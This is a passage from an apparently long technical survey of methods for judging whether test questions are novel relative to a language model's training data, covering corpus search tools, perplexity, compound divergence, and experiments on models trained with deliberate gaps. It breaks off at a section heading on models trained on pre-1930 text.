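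A count of zero does not rule out a semantic duplicate such as "Find the combined number of legs on 4 herons and 7 spiders", which shares almost no phrase with the original question. A positive count can overstate how much a model has seen of a concept. Many matches for "Dax" refer to the German share index, which would not have taught a model what an experimenter means by the word. Infini-gram can return the matching documents, so the tester can check how they use the term.

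### Counting parts that appear together

The useful count for a novel combination is how often its parts appear near each other. Infini-gram's service accepts queries such as "spiders AND herons" and counts the places where the two words are at most 100 tokens apart, a limit the user can raise to 1,000. If either word has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the total.

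This shortcut is risky for tests of novelty. Suppose 5 million documents mention spiders and 30 of them mention herons nearby. The sample covers 1% of the documents, so it includes 0.3 of the 30 on average, and the service returns zero about three-quarters of the time. According to the documentation, even "birds AND oil" might return zero. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) used a different search tool for pairs because infini-gram's approximate counts sometimes missed the rare ones.

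Wang and colleagues turned such counts into probabilities. For a phrase *x* from a question and a phrase *y* from its answer,

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *C*(*x*, *y*) / *C*(*x*),

where *C*(*x*, *y*) counts how often the two appear in the same document and *C*(*x*) counts *x* alone. If an English phrase occurs 2,000 times and shares a document with its French translation 500 times, the probability is 0.25. To choose the pairs, a program keeps those with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The method can link phrases that are pages apart.

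A low count is more surprising when the parts are common. Dolma has 3.4 billion documents. If two unrelated words each appeared in 10,000 of them at random, the expected number containing both would be 10,000² / 3.4 billion, or about 0.03, so a count of zero would be unsurprising. If each word appeared in a million documents, the expected number would be about 290, and a count of zero would be very surprising. The count also doesn't measure how the parts are related, since a document such as a field guide to wetlands can mention both spiders and herons without adding their numbers of legs together.

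### Predicting from the longest match

Liu and colleagues also use the index to predict text. A classical n-gram model predicts the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones, by looking up what followed them in the corpus. The "infinity-gram" model has no fixed number. It takes the longest run of tokens, ending at the current position, that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If that run is *s*, the probability of the next token *w* is

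*P*(*w*) = count(*s* followed by *w*) / count(*s*).

Suppose the text so far is "I love natural language", and the corpus contains "natural language" but not "love natural language". The probability of "processing" is then the count of "natural language processing" divided by the count of "natural language".

On documents outside the corpus, this method gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-token model. The figure exceeded 75% where the match was at least 15 tokens long. Because the method only looks up what followed a phrase, it shows roughly how much copying alone can predict. A test question is poor evidence of generalisation if the method predicts the right answer. Even when the method fails, the language model being tested could have learned the answer from a paraphrase.

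The length of the match also shows where a question leaves familiar text. For example, if each word in "seven spiders and four trelks have" is one token, no run that includes "trelks" exists in the corpus, so the prediction after "have" uses only that word and ignores the spiders. With real tokens, the match might also include the last fragment of "trelks", if an unrelated word in the corpus ends with the same fragment and is followed by "have".

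In practice the matches are short. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% of the matches on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, were five tokens or fewer. Such a short match often leaves out the part of the question that determines the answer. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the method was good at finishing a name such as "Trinity College" once the name had begun, but not at recalling facts.

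### Correlating corpus and model probabilities

A further step is to compare these corpus-based probabilities with the model's own. For each test item, the researcher calculates both probabilities for the correct answer, ranks the items by each, and measures how well the rankings agree. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose five answers rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by the corpus and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by the model. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

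Wang and colleagues call this correlation distributional memorization. They measured it with both document pairs and longest matches in Pythia, a family of open models trained on a corpus called the Pile. The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, weaker for MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), and not significant for translation. It increased with model size only for TriviaQA.

Defining generalisation as the opposite of this correlation seems too generous. A model that assigned probabilities at random would have a correlation near zero without having generalised at all, so the measure needs to be reported with accuracy. A model that generalises to some extent could also have a high correlation, because it may understand common subjects better. The correlation describes a whole set of items, so it cannot show whether a model copied any particular answer.

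The choice of corpus-based probability also matters. Li and colleagues tracked the longest-match version through Pythia's training. It peaked, then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA kept improving. The later gains probably came from connections longer than a typical match of about five tokens.

### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrases, a search has to compare meanings. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, do this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with open corpora. They ask whether anything in the corpus resembles what a model has written. The procedure has five steps:

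1. Cut the corpus into passages of up to 512 tokens, and have a small model convert each into an embedding.
2. Convert the text under test into an embedding in the same way, and retrieve the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to it.
3. Cut the text and the retrieved passages into pieces of equal length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and score them with a slower model that compares them token by token.
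4. Keep the best score for each piece of the text, and divide it by the number of tokens.
5. Divide the result by the average score of human-written text that was not in the corpus, and take the median over all the pieces.

A ratio below 1 means that the text is less similar to anything in the corpus than the human writing is. This human baseline is necessary because a raw similarity score is hard to interpret. Two people who write independently about the same subject will produce similar passages, and the baseline measures how much similarity to expect. For general writing, Davydov and colleagues used a baseline of 1,210 documents from Reddit and scientific papers.

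Without any context, the models wrote text that was closer to the corpus than the human writing was, at every length. Given 1,000 tokens of a human document, SmolLM wrote continuations that were about as novel as the human ones. For factual and mathematical questions, the researchers counted only correct answers, because nonsense is also dissimilar to everything in the corpus.

The method was designed for model outputs, so testers have to adapt it for queries. A query may have only fifteen tokens, which leaves one piece to score and no median to smooth out errors. The baseline has to consist of human-written questions of similar length and subject that are known to be absent from the corpus. Someone also has to check that each query makes sense, because a garbled one will look novel too.

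Invented words are harder to handle. The embedding model has no meaning for "trelk" either, so it is likely to place the question about spiders and trelks near other questions about animals' legs. This helps a tester find out whether the method is familiar, but it hides the only new part of the question. Testers therefore need to use both meaning-based and exact search.

Unlike a novel output, a novel query is not evidence about what the model did. Its answer may still be in the corpus, so the tester should search for the question and the expected answer together, as well as for the question alone. Even then, the search can miss a relevant passage that is not among the 100 nearest, because the more careful comparison considers only those.

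### Using the model's surprise

All these searches need the corpus. Perplexity needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the query. It is the exponential of the average penalty per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th token and *n* is the number of tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64, the perplexity is 8, as though the model had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

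Perplexity has a weakness as a measure of distance because it averages over all the tokens, which can hide an unfamiliar one. For example, a 20-token question has a perplexity of about 7.4 if 19 of its tokens have a probability of 1/4 and one, from an invented word, has a probability of one in a million. A question on a familiar subject in clumsy English, with a probability of 1/10 for every token, has a perplexity of 10. The clumsy question therefore appears more novel, so it helps to report the probability of the least likely token as well as the perplexity.

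A model can assign high probability to a text it has never seen. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may continue with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. They divide the probability of the continuation after its original opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A large ratio suggests that the model memorised that particular passage. For the largest models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion counted as memorised failed this stricter test.

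Surprise also depends heavily on wording. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested models on sentences absent from their training data in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar it is in meaning to those words. None of these measures whether the idea in the sentence is new.

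Perplexity is still useful for separating items that a corpus search cannot. Every term in PhantomBench has a count of zero, but models assign some of them higher probability than others. Jung and Gonen found a rank correlation of 0.19 between a term's log-probability and how often models fabricated an answer about it, which is weak but had the same direction in all seven models. A tester can also compare a query with its matched control, such as the same question about beetles, to see how much the new word raises perplexity. Both figures must come from the same model, since perplexities are not comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

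### Divergence between training and test sets

When researchers generate the training data themselves, they can measure distance from it exactly. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2019) distinguishes atoms, the basic elements of a dataset, from compounds, the combinations of those elements. Its dataset consists of questions about films and people that a program built from a set of rules. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the program recorded the rules it used for each question. The rules are the atoms, and their combinations are the compounds.

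Let *p* be the share of an atom or compound in the training set and *q* its share in the test set. The divergence is

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵃ*q*¹⁻ᵃ,

where the sum runs over all the atoms or all the compounds. It is 0 when the two sets have identical shares and 1 when they have nothing in common. A good test of novel combinations has a low atom divergence, which Keysers and colleagues keep at or below 0.02, and a high compound divergence.

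They set *a* to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets equally, and to 0.1 for compounds. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024), which applies the measure to pairs of verbs and nouns, explains that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than whether its shares in the two sets match. Raising the training share to the power 0.1 has this effect, because 0.5 becomes 0.93 and 0.01 becomes 0.63, but 0 stays 0.

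Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of "red cube" and "blue ball" and is tested on equal numbers of "red ball" and "blue cube". Each of the four words makes up a quarter of the words in both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 0. The sets share no compounds, so every term in the compound sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

If all four combinations are equally common in the test, two of them have a training share of 0.5 and a test share of 0.25. The compound divergence is then 1 − 2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9), or about 0.46. Swapping the two sets, so that the model trains on all four combinations and is tested on only two, lowers the divergence to about 0.07, because every combination in the test now appears in the training set.

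The same calculation distinguishes new combinations of known words from queries that contain unseen words. If the test is "red trelk" and "blue cube", the compound divergence is still 1, but the atom divergence rises from 0 to 0.25 because one of the four test words, "trelk", never occurred in training.

Compound divergence depends on what the researcher counts as an atom. As Moisio and colleagues point out, it is also calculated from only the inputs or only the outputs, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to get from one to the other. Researchers disagree about whether a high compound divergence predicts failure. For a model trained on the web, nobody has a complete list of atoms and compounds, and the formula has little practical use without one.

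### Models with private training data

Testers can't use most of these measures on a closed model, so they use substitutes. For programming languages, they can count the public code repositories that use each language. A language with a few hundred repositories has presumably contributed much less text to the corpus than Python has. The count is only a rough guide, because model developers filter and deduplicate their data, and because models also learn languages from manuals and forum posts. The count should date from before the model's knowledge cutoff, since a language may have become popular afterwards.

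Dated collections help establish when a term appeared. Infini-gram mini has separate indexes for seven monthly snapshots of the web, from January to July 2025, each with more than 2 billion documents. Infini-News' *API v2* lets users restrict a search of news articles to certain years. If a term is missing from snapshots before a model's cutoff and common in those after it, the term was probably not in the model's pretraining data. But new snapshots also contain old pages, and no snapshot covers the whole web.

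Researchers also search an open corpus as a substitute for a private training corpus. Jung and Gonen used Dolma for all 23 of their models, although only one, OLMo-7B, was trained on that version of it. Dolma contains no text from after 2023, while some of the models date from 2026. Finding a phrase in a substitute corpus is more informative than not finding it. If a phrase appears on thousands of public web pages, the developers of a large model have very likely collected some of those pages. If it appears on none, the training data may still contain it in newer text, licensed books or private data.

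The largest blind spot is the training that follows pretraining. Developers commission example answers, generate practice problems with other models, and may use conversations with users. Much of this text has never been on the web, so a puzzle with no matches in any public index could still closely resemble an exercise the model practised thousands of times. Spiesberger and colleagues could find such near-copies in Olmo 3's later-stage data only because the developers had released that data. The amount of text involved may be small. In Infini-gram's list of indexes, the one for a fully trained OLMo 2 model has about 35 billion more tokens than the one for the family's main pretraining data, a difference of less than 1%.

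One response is to test open and closed models on the same questions. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented language rules to several models without giving any examples of correct output. They included OLMo because it is open and GPT-4o, a closed model, because they expected it to perform well. The rules require output that is unlikely in natural text, so copying is implausible for either model. Outsiders cannot search GPT-4o's training data, so for that model this judgement depends on the design of the rules. Success by the open model is easier to check, but it may be too weak to succeed.

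### What each measure can establish

| Measure | What it requires | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match count | A searchable corpus | That a phrase occurs in the corpus, or is unattested there | Paraphrases, spelling variants and other meanings of the same word |
| Co-occurrence count | A searchable corpus, with exact counts for rare pairs | That familiar parts appear near each other or in the same document | How the parts are related; links through a third concept |
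| Longest-match prediction | A searchable corpus | That copying a short phrase would be enough to predict the answer | Anything earlier in the text than the match |
| Rank correlation | A corpus and the model's probabilities | That a model's probabilities follow corpus frequencies across a set of items | Whether a particular answer was copied; whether the answers are right |
| Meaning-based search | The full corpus, embeddings and a suitable baseline | That the corpus has a passage with similar content, or that the search found none | New words in familiar settings; passages outside the first 100 |
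| Perplexity | The model's probabilities | That the wording is unusual for this model | Whether the idea is new; one strange word in a long question |
| Atom and compound divergence | A complete record of the training and test sets | How far a test set uses familiar parts in new combinations | Differences in difficulty; parts the researcher did not define |
| Repository counts and dated snapshots | Public records from before the cutoff | That a subject was probably rare, or a term probably too recent | Private text and undisclosed later training |
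| Stand-in corpus | An open corpus similar to the private one | That a model has probably seen a common phrase | Text that only the private corpus contains |

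## Models trained from scratch with a known gap

Generating or filtering all of a model's training data is the surest way to know what the data lacks. Some researchers do this with small models, leaving out one concept or combination on purpose and then testing each model on it. These models learn from toy languages or a modest amount of text in which every question has an answer, so they cannot learn to abstain. A wrong answer has the same form as a right one, and the experiments can only show when a model generalises and what it produces when it doesn't.

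### Letter strings and two operations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, still works on problems unlike the training data. The test environment, DataAlchemy, contains only strings of letters and a few operations on them. The main experiments use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each question gives a string and two operations, and the model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final answer. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the intermediate step is NCCY and the answer is CCYN.

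The tests follow the four levels of novelty. Under exact match, a reply is correct only if both the step and the answer are right.

| Level | Example of training combinations | Combination tested | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen before | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| Novel combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| Partly unseen | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Wholly unseen | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

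Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The two zeros at the bottom of the table are poor evidence for this. The symbol F2 never appears in the training data of a model trained only on F1, and the question doesn't define it, so the model could score above zero only by luck. The novel combination is the fair test because the training data shows what each operation does.

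The models also did poorly on lengths they hadn't been trained on. After training on four-letter strings, they got no strings of three or five letters right, and one model answered a question about the five-letter string IGLLQ with the four letters TYYV. After training on questions with two operations, they mostly failed on questions with one or three. Rearranging the letters within the strings also brought exact match to zero.

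### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

On novel combinations, the models got every intermediate step right but almost every final answer wrong. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models followed the most similar combination from training. In their example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2, moving the U to the end and answering HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet and applying it twice restores the original.

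The rare correct answers fit this explanation. F1 and F2 have the same effect on a string such as ANAN, in which each letter is 13 places from the next, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right result. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 (0.006%) have this pattern. This rounds to the reported 0.01%, so coincidence can account for the whole score.

The reverse happened when models trained on F1 followed by F2 had to do F2 followed by F1. They got 0% of the steps and 100% of the answers right. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the models wrote the step for the order they knew and still reached the correct answer. For example, APPL becomes CCYN by way of either NCCY or PPLA. Anyone marking only the answers would have reported perfect generalisation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string,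 for which the order does matter, the share of correct answers fell to zero.

The models recovered quickly when fine-tuned on data that included the missing combination. A share of 0.015% was generally enough, which is about 70 examples if it is a share of all four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of data the model has seen. But a model that had only memorised strings and their answers would have needed far more than 70 examples. More likely, the models had learned both operations but picked up the wrong rule for when to use them. In training on F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1, an initial F2 is always followed by F1. This data fits both the rule "apply the second symbol's operation" and the rule "after F2, do F1". A few examples of F2 F2 rule out the second of these.

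Recovery was harder on unfamiliar strings, and here the evidence supports Zhao and colleagues. Extra examples helped when they closely resembled the test strings, but had almost no effect once they differed from the test strings by three edits.

### A bound on the test error

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Let *R*(test) be a model's average loss on the test distribution, *R*(train) its average loss on its *n* training examples, and *B* the largest loss possible on one item. With probability at least 1 − δ,

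*R*(test) ≤ *R*(train) + 2*B* · TV + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of items. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The last term allows for chance in drawing the training examples. With *B* = 1, no training error, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and TV = 0.1, the test loss is at most 0 + 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212.

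The bound becomes useless once the distance reaches one half, because the middle term is then at least *B* and the average loss can't exceed *B*. In DataAlchemy's tests of new combinations, the training and test questions do not overlap, so the distance is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*. It is equally uninformative about a novel combination and a wholly unseen one. A tighter proof could remove the factor of 2 for a loss between 0 and *B*, but the bound at a distance of 1 would still be at least *B*, and therefore still useless.

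Total variation also ignores how similar the unseen items are to the seen ones. If a model trains only on questions about spiders and beetles, a test about spiders and herons is at distance 1 from its training data, and so is a test on French poetry. But the model would probably do worse on the poetry.

A high upper bound on error doesn't prove failure either. A program that applied F1 and F2 correctly every time would make no mistakes on any of the four levels, but its bound on the new combinations would still be 2*B* or more.

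The last term has another problem. The proof treats the model as independent of the training examples, but training fits the model to them. A model that memorised its examples could have no training loss but a large loss on new examples from the same distribution, and the inequality would fail. The usual remedy is to add a term for the range of functions the model could have learned. In the paper's second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially as the number of novel parts grows, but the proof assumes that each novel part multiplies that chance by a factor below one. The case for the mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

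### Composing single steps

A later experiment, in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026), had a very different result. It used five operations on strings of Greek letters: reverse, rotate, substitute, duplicate and deduplicate. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of a single operation and tested it on chains of several. The model got 91.8% of three-step chains right when it wrote out the steps, but 10.9% when it gave just the answer.

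This model, Qwen3-4B, had already learned from a huge amount of text, so the gap was known only for the fine-tuning data. The pretraining text must have included plenty of code that reverses and rotates lists. Still, the fine-tuning data contained no chains, so by DataAlchemy's standard the model should have failed on them.

Liang and colleagues also repeated the design of Lake and Baroni's "jump" test, in which one operation appears in training only on its own while the others also appear in chains. With written steps, accuracy on nine-step chains ranged from 66.7% when the isolated operation was duplicate to 87.1% when it was reverse. Without them, accuracy stayed below 10% for all five operations.

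Their theory explains how this can work. Suppose that solving a question takes *T* steps and the model writes *k* tokens at each. If its first choice for a token is wrong, the right token had a probability of at most one half, so the penalty was at least log 2. Averaged over the *k* tokens, a wrong step costs at least (log 2)/*k*. A low average penalty therefore limits how often a step can go wrong, and adding up the steps limits how often the final answer can. If *Rᵢ* is the average penalty at step *i* and *B* is again the largest possible loss,

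*R*(target) ≤ (*Bk* / log 2) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₜ), with *t* = *T*.

The bound doesn't include the distance between whole questions, so it can be low even when training and test questions don't overlap at all (a total variation distance of 1), as long as each individual step is familiar. But the bound is loose, because *B*/log 2 is more than 2 under the paper's assumptions. With ten tokens per step and an average penalty of only 0.001 at each of nine steps, the bound exceeds 0.18.

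Making every step familiar is hard, and training on single operations did not fully achieve it. The model's accuracy fell from 91.8% at three steps to 22.3% at nine. If mistakes had been equally likely at every step, accuracy at nine steps would have been about 77%. The steps must have become harder in longer chains, probably because the model had never had to keep track of a long list of remaining operations. Training on three-step chains instead, with the total number of steps held roughly equal, raised nine-step accuracy to 79.3%. Accuracy also fell when Liang and colleagues stopped the model from writing down the remaining operations and the current input, from an average of 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains.

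### Equivalent combinations and missing partners

Small models trained from scratch can also handle novel combinations, so pretraining may not explain the disagreement. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on chains of two to six operations, drawn from a set of six. They used 80% of the possible chains for training and tested on the rest. In one version, each operation was a random code that replaced every letter with a fixed other letter. Models trained to write out each step got nearly all the new chains right, while those trained to give only the answer got none right, even for chains of two.

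The answer-only models appeared to do much better when Pruthi and colleagues added an operation that does nothing. "Do nothing, then apply the code" and "apply the code, then do nothing" are different chains with the same result, so a model trained on one has effectively been trained on the other. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence and measured its influence with ordinary string operations, such as sorting letters and picking out the vowels. Answer-only accuracy was 4% when no test chains had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did.

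The result depends on what counts as equivalent. For those figures, two chains counted as equivalent if they gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues required agreement on 95%, accuracy was 84% on the test that supposedly had no equivalents in the training data, because many partial equivalents remained there. A tester who checks only for exact equivalents could easily mistake this accuracy for generalisation.

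In DataAlchemy's strangest result, the models got every answer right but every step wrong. This happened with F1 F2 and F2 F1 because the two combinations are equivalent. The answers failed on F2 F2, which isn't equivalent to any of the other three combinations.

Larger models benefit from equivalents too. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same functions, and very little when it didn't. The pattern held after they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not just matching names to outputs. They could not control the structure of the programs outside an artificial setting, and they do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

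The second factor they studied is module coverage, or how well the training data covers the positions and neighbours that each operation has in the test. Accuracy fell for both kinds of model as the positions shifted between training and test. The step-by-step models of Pruthi and colleagues coped with chains of two, where every test pair is missing from training by design, so the missing pair F2 F2 does not by itself explain why DataAlchemy's models failed. On average, each of the six operations in Pruthi and colleagues' work started about five different training pairs, whereas F2 in DataAlchemy came before only F1. Training on an operation with five different followers encourages a model to use the next symbol, but if the follower is always the same, the model can ignore that symbol and still make no errors in training.

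| Study | Operations | Chains in training | Written steps | Accuracy on new chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | Three of the four pairs | Yes | 0.01% |
| Pruthi and colleagues, letter codes | 6 | 80% of chains | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| Pruthi and colleagues, letter codes | 6 | 80% of chains | No | 0% |
| Liang and colleagues, pretrained model | 5 | None, single steps only | Yes | 91.8% at three steps, 22.3% at nine |
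| Liang and colleagues, pretrained model | 5 | None, single steps only | No | 10.9% at three steps, 0.7% at nine |

The variety of the training chains and the use of written steps explain most of the differences in this table. Pretraining probably helped Qwen3-4B, but a pretrained model can still fail on novel combinations after narrow fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on DataAlchemy. On novel combinations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. The fine-tuning took 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples counting repeats, all built from the same few combinations. Afterwards, neither model could do tasks that required only one operation, which suggests that they had learned a rigid two-step template.

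### Variety and compound divergence

The SCAN experiments of Moisio and colleagues fit this explanation, since extra verbs and sentence patterns made a rare one easier. They found the same effect in COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. In its training data, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" never appear as the subject of a sentence, only as the object. The test sentences use them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

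Accuracy on these sentences was 1.7% with the original patterns, even after Moisio and colleagues added 60% more sentences of the same kinds. It rose when they varied the noun phrases step by step, still keeping the tested combination out of the training data. Adding phrases like "a dog eating a bone" to subjects and objects raised accuracy to 16.8%. Adding adjectives then raised it to 26.0%, relative clauses to 55.4% and plurals to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which leave noun phrases unchanged, made no clear difference. Two invented noun-phrase patterns raised accuracy to 92.4%.

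When the amount of training data is fixed, adding the wrong kind of variety can lower accuracy. In SCAN, with 10 extra verbs in training, adding 90 sentence patterns raised accuracy on the held-out verb "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, adding the same patterns lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%, because each verb then had fewer examples.

These results seem to contradict an established finding. Keysers and colleagues introduced compound divergence, a measure of how much a test set's combinations differ from those in training, and found that accuracy falls sharply as divergence increases. Across the SCAN variants of Moisio and colleagues, accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.94 for new verbs and 0.96 and 0.89 for two kinds of sentence pattern.

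Compound divergence can rise for two reasons. Keysers and colleagues increased the share of test combinations that were missing from training. Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and broadened the training data. Suppose a model trains on "red ball" and "blue cube" in equal numbers, and the test consists of "red ball" and "blue ball". The compound divergence is 0.50. Now add balls and cubes in green, yellow, black and white to the training data, with all ten combinations equally common. The divergence rises to 0.57, because "red ball" makes up a smaller share of the training data. But the model has now seen four colours applied to both shapes, which makes "blue ball" easier to work out. A divergence figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report whether the training set or the test set changed.

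### Arithmetic without zero

All these tests recombine things the model saw in training. In the zero experiment, Zeng and colleagues instead tested whether a model can arrive at a concept that its training data never uses. They left the number zero out of the training sums but kept the digit 0 in answers such as 10, where it made up 2.5% of the tokens the models learned to predict.

Ordinary web text is full of arithmetic, so they also had to filter the text used for pretraining. They started from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, turned numbers below a million into words, and discarded any text that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=". This left 45.1% of the documents. A model trained on them assigned much lower probabilities to sums than one trained on unfiltered text, which suggests the filter worked. But the filtered text still contained the idea behind the notation,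 because the filter kept words such as "zero" and "nothing", as well as dates and times in common formats.

The models failed to learn zero whether they were pretrained on filtered text, on unfiltered text or not at all. Zeng and colleagues also tested two open models with a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B. Because zero had appeared many times in these models' pretraining data, they replaced all the digits with new symbols. Both models still failed, so pretraining on zero under its usual symbol did not help them recognise it under another.

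This failure is more informative than DataAlchemy's zeros because the training data contained enough information to work out the answer. The training sums include answers of 9, 10, 11 and 12, and a person who noticed the order could work out that the last digit of 10 stands for one less than 1.

As in DataAlchemy, a few examples improved accuracy substantially. The model pretrained on filtered text passed 60% accuracy with only 64 zero problems and 90% with 1,024. Zeng and colleagues estimated how many zero problems a model without pretraining would have needed to match each accuracy the pretrained model reached. Pretraining reduced the number by 48.5% on average (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%). Learning from text without arithmetic evidently helped with arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't show what the model learned from the text.

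The models did better when the withheld digit was from the middle of the range than when it was zero or nine. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment in base 8, where the highest digit is seven, to check that this was not specific to nine. Zero and seven were then the hardest. The researchers suggest that a model can interpolate between neighbouring digits but can't extrapolate past the last one.

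Their table of errors, which covers a single training run, supports this. When the model had never seen 2 in a sum, 76% of its wrong answers to sums containing 2 matched the result of reading the 2 as a 3. It usually read an unfamiliar 8 as 7, 0 as 4 or 5, and 9 as 5 or 6. The model seems to have placed each unfamiliar digit too close to the middle of the range, which would explain why 0 and 9, at the ends, shifted the most.

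### Three kinds of new mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a mathematical problem can go beyond a model's training. In exploratory generalisation, the method stays the same but the problem gets harder. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles in eight-sided figures is tested on a twelve-sided one. Compositional generalisation requires combining two skills learned separately. In transformative generalisation, the familiar method fails or becomes impractically long, and the model has to find another.

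They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model, on 1,000 problems for each test. Exploratory generalisation improved most. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the training difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. The gains for geometry were 31 and 8 points. Training improved the separate skills but helped little on problems that combined them. Accuracy on problems that needed a new method mostly stayed near zero, and training lowered it on one type, about matrix rank.

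These combinations are harder than DataAlchemy's because Sun and colleagues designed them so that applying one skill after the other would not be enough. That may be why written steps did not solve the problem here as they did for Liang and colleagues. Nobody outside Qwen's developer can check what was in the model's pretraining data, so the only known gap is in the added training. The paper also tested leading models from early 2025, but those scores are now too old to be a good guide to what models can do.

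### From small models to large ones

A small model with a known gap lets researchers answer questions that they can't answer with a large one. If the training data contains no equivalent of the test and the model still answers correctly, it must have generalised. If the researcher changes only the variety of the data and accuracy rises from 1.7% to 92.4%, the change in variety caused the improvement. Testers of a commercial model can see that an answer is right, but they seldom know what the model was trained on and can't retrain it on different data to compare.

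Failures in these models are harder to generalize to models trained on real language. A failure shows that a particular training set and procedure were not enough, and the training sets here are extremely narrow. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern of failure in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and take this as evidence that scale doesn't help. But all those models trained on the same few combinations of only two operations, so the comparison varied model size but not the variety of training data. In web text, a common operation such as reversing a list occurs alongside thousands of others, which is much closer to the conditions under which small models succeed. Moisio and colleagues also warn against applying conclusions from simplified datasets to models trained on real language.

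The results suggest that a large model is likely to fail on a concept that its corpus shows in only one setting, much like "jump" or F2, however large the rest of the corpus is. The zero experiment leaves open whether size would help, since its largest models had a billion parameters and none of them wrote out intermediate steps. Testing this properly would require a much larger model with an equally well-documented gap. Filtering a concept out of trillions of tokens is difficult, but one alternative is to train only on text written before the concept existed.

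## Questions later than the training data

If a model learns only from text written before a certain date, testers know without searching that its training corpus contains no later events, inventions or words. For example, text from 1930 cannot include the winner of an election held in 1936. A cutoff date excludes far more than filtering out a single concept such as zero, and the correct answers to questions about the excluded material are already on record.

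A question dated after the training data guarantees only that the event or invention itself is missing from the data. Most of its parts may be present. Inventors had been trying out helicopters for more than twenty years by 1930, so Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent would be a new combination of existing ideas for a model trained on text up to 1930. A word coined after the cutoff is missing entirely, but no model could work out its meaning without a definition or some context.

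The guarantee also depends on how accurately the texts are dated. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents a family of models for scientific text, one for each cutoff year, and dates every document by the latest time it could have been written. Each model is trained from scratch and has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because a tokenizer built from later text could contain whole tokens for words coined after the model's cutoff year.

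### A model from 1930 and its twin

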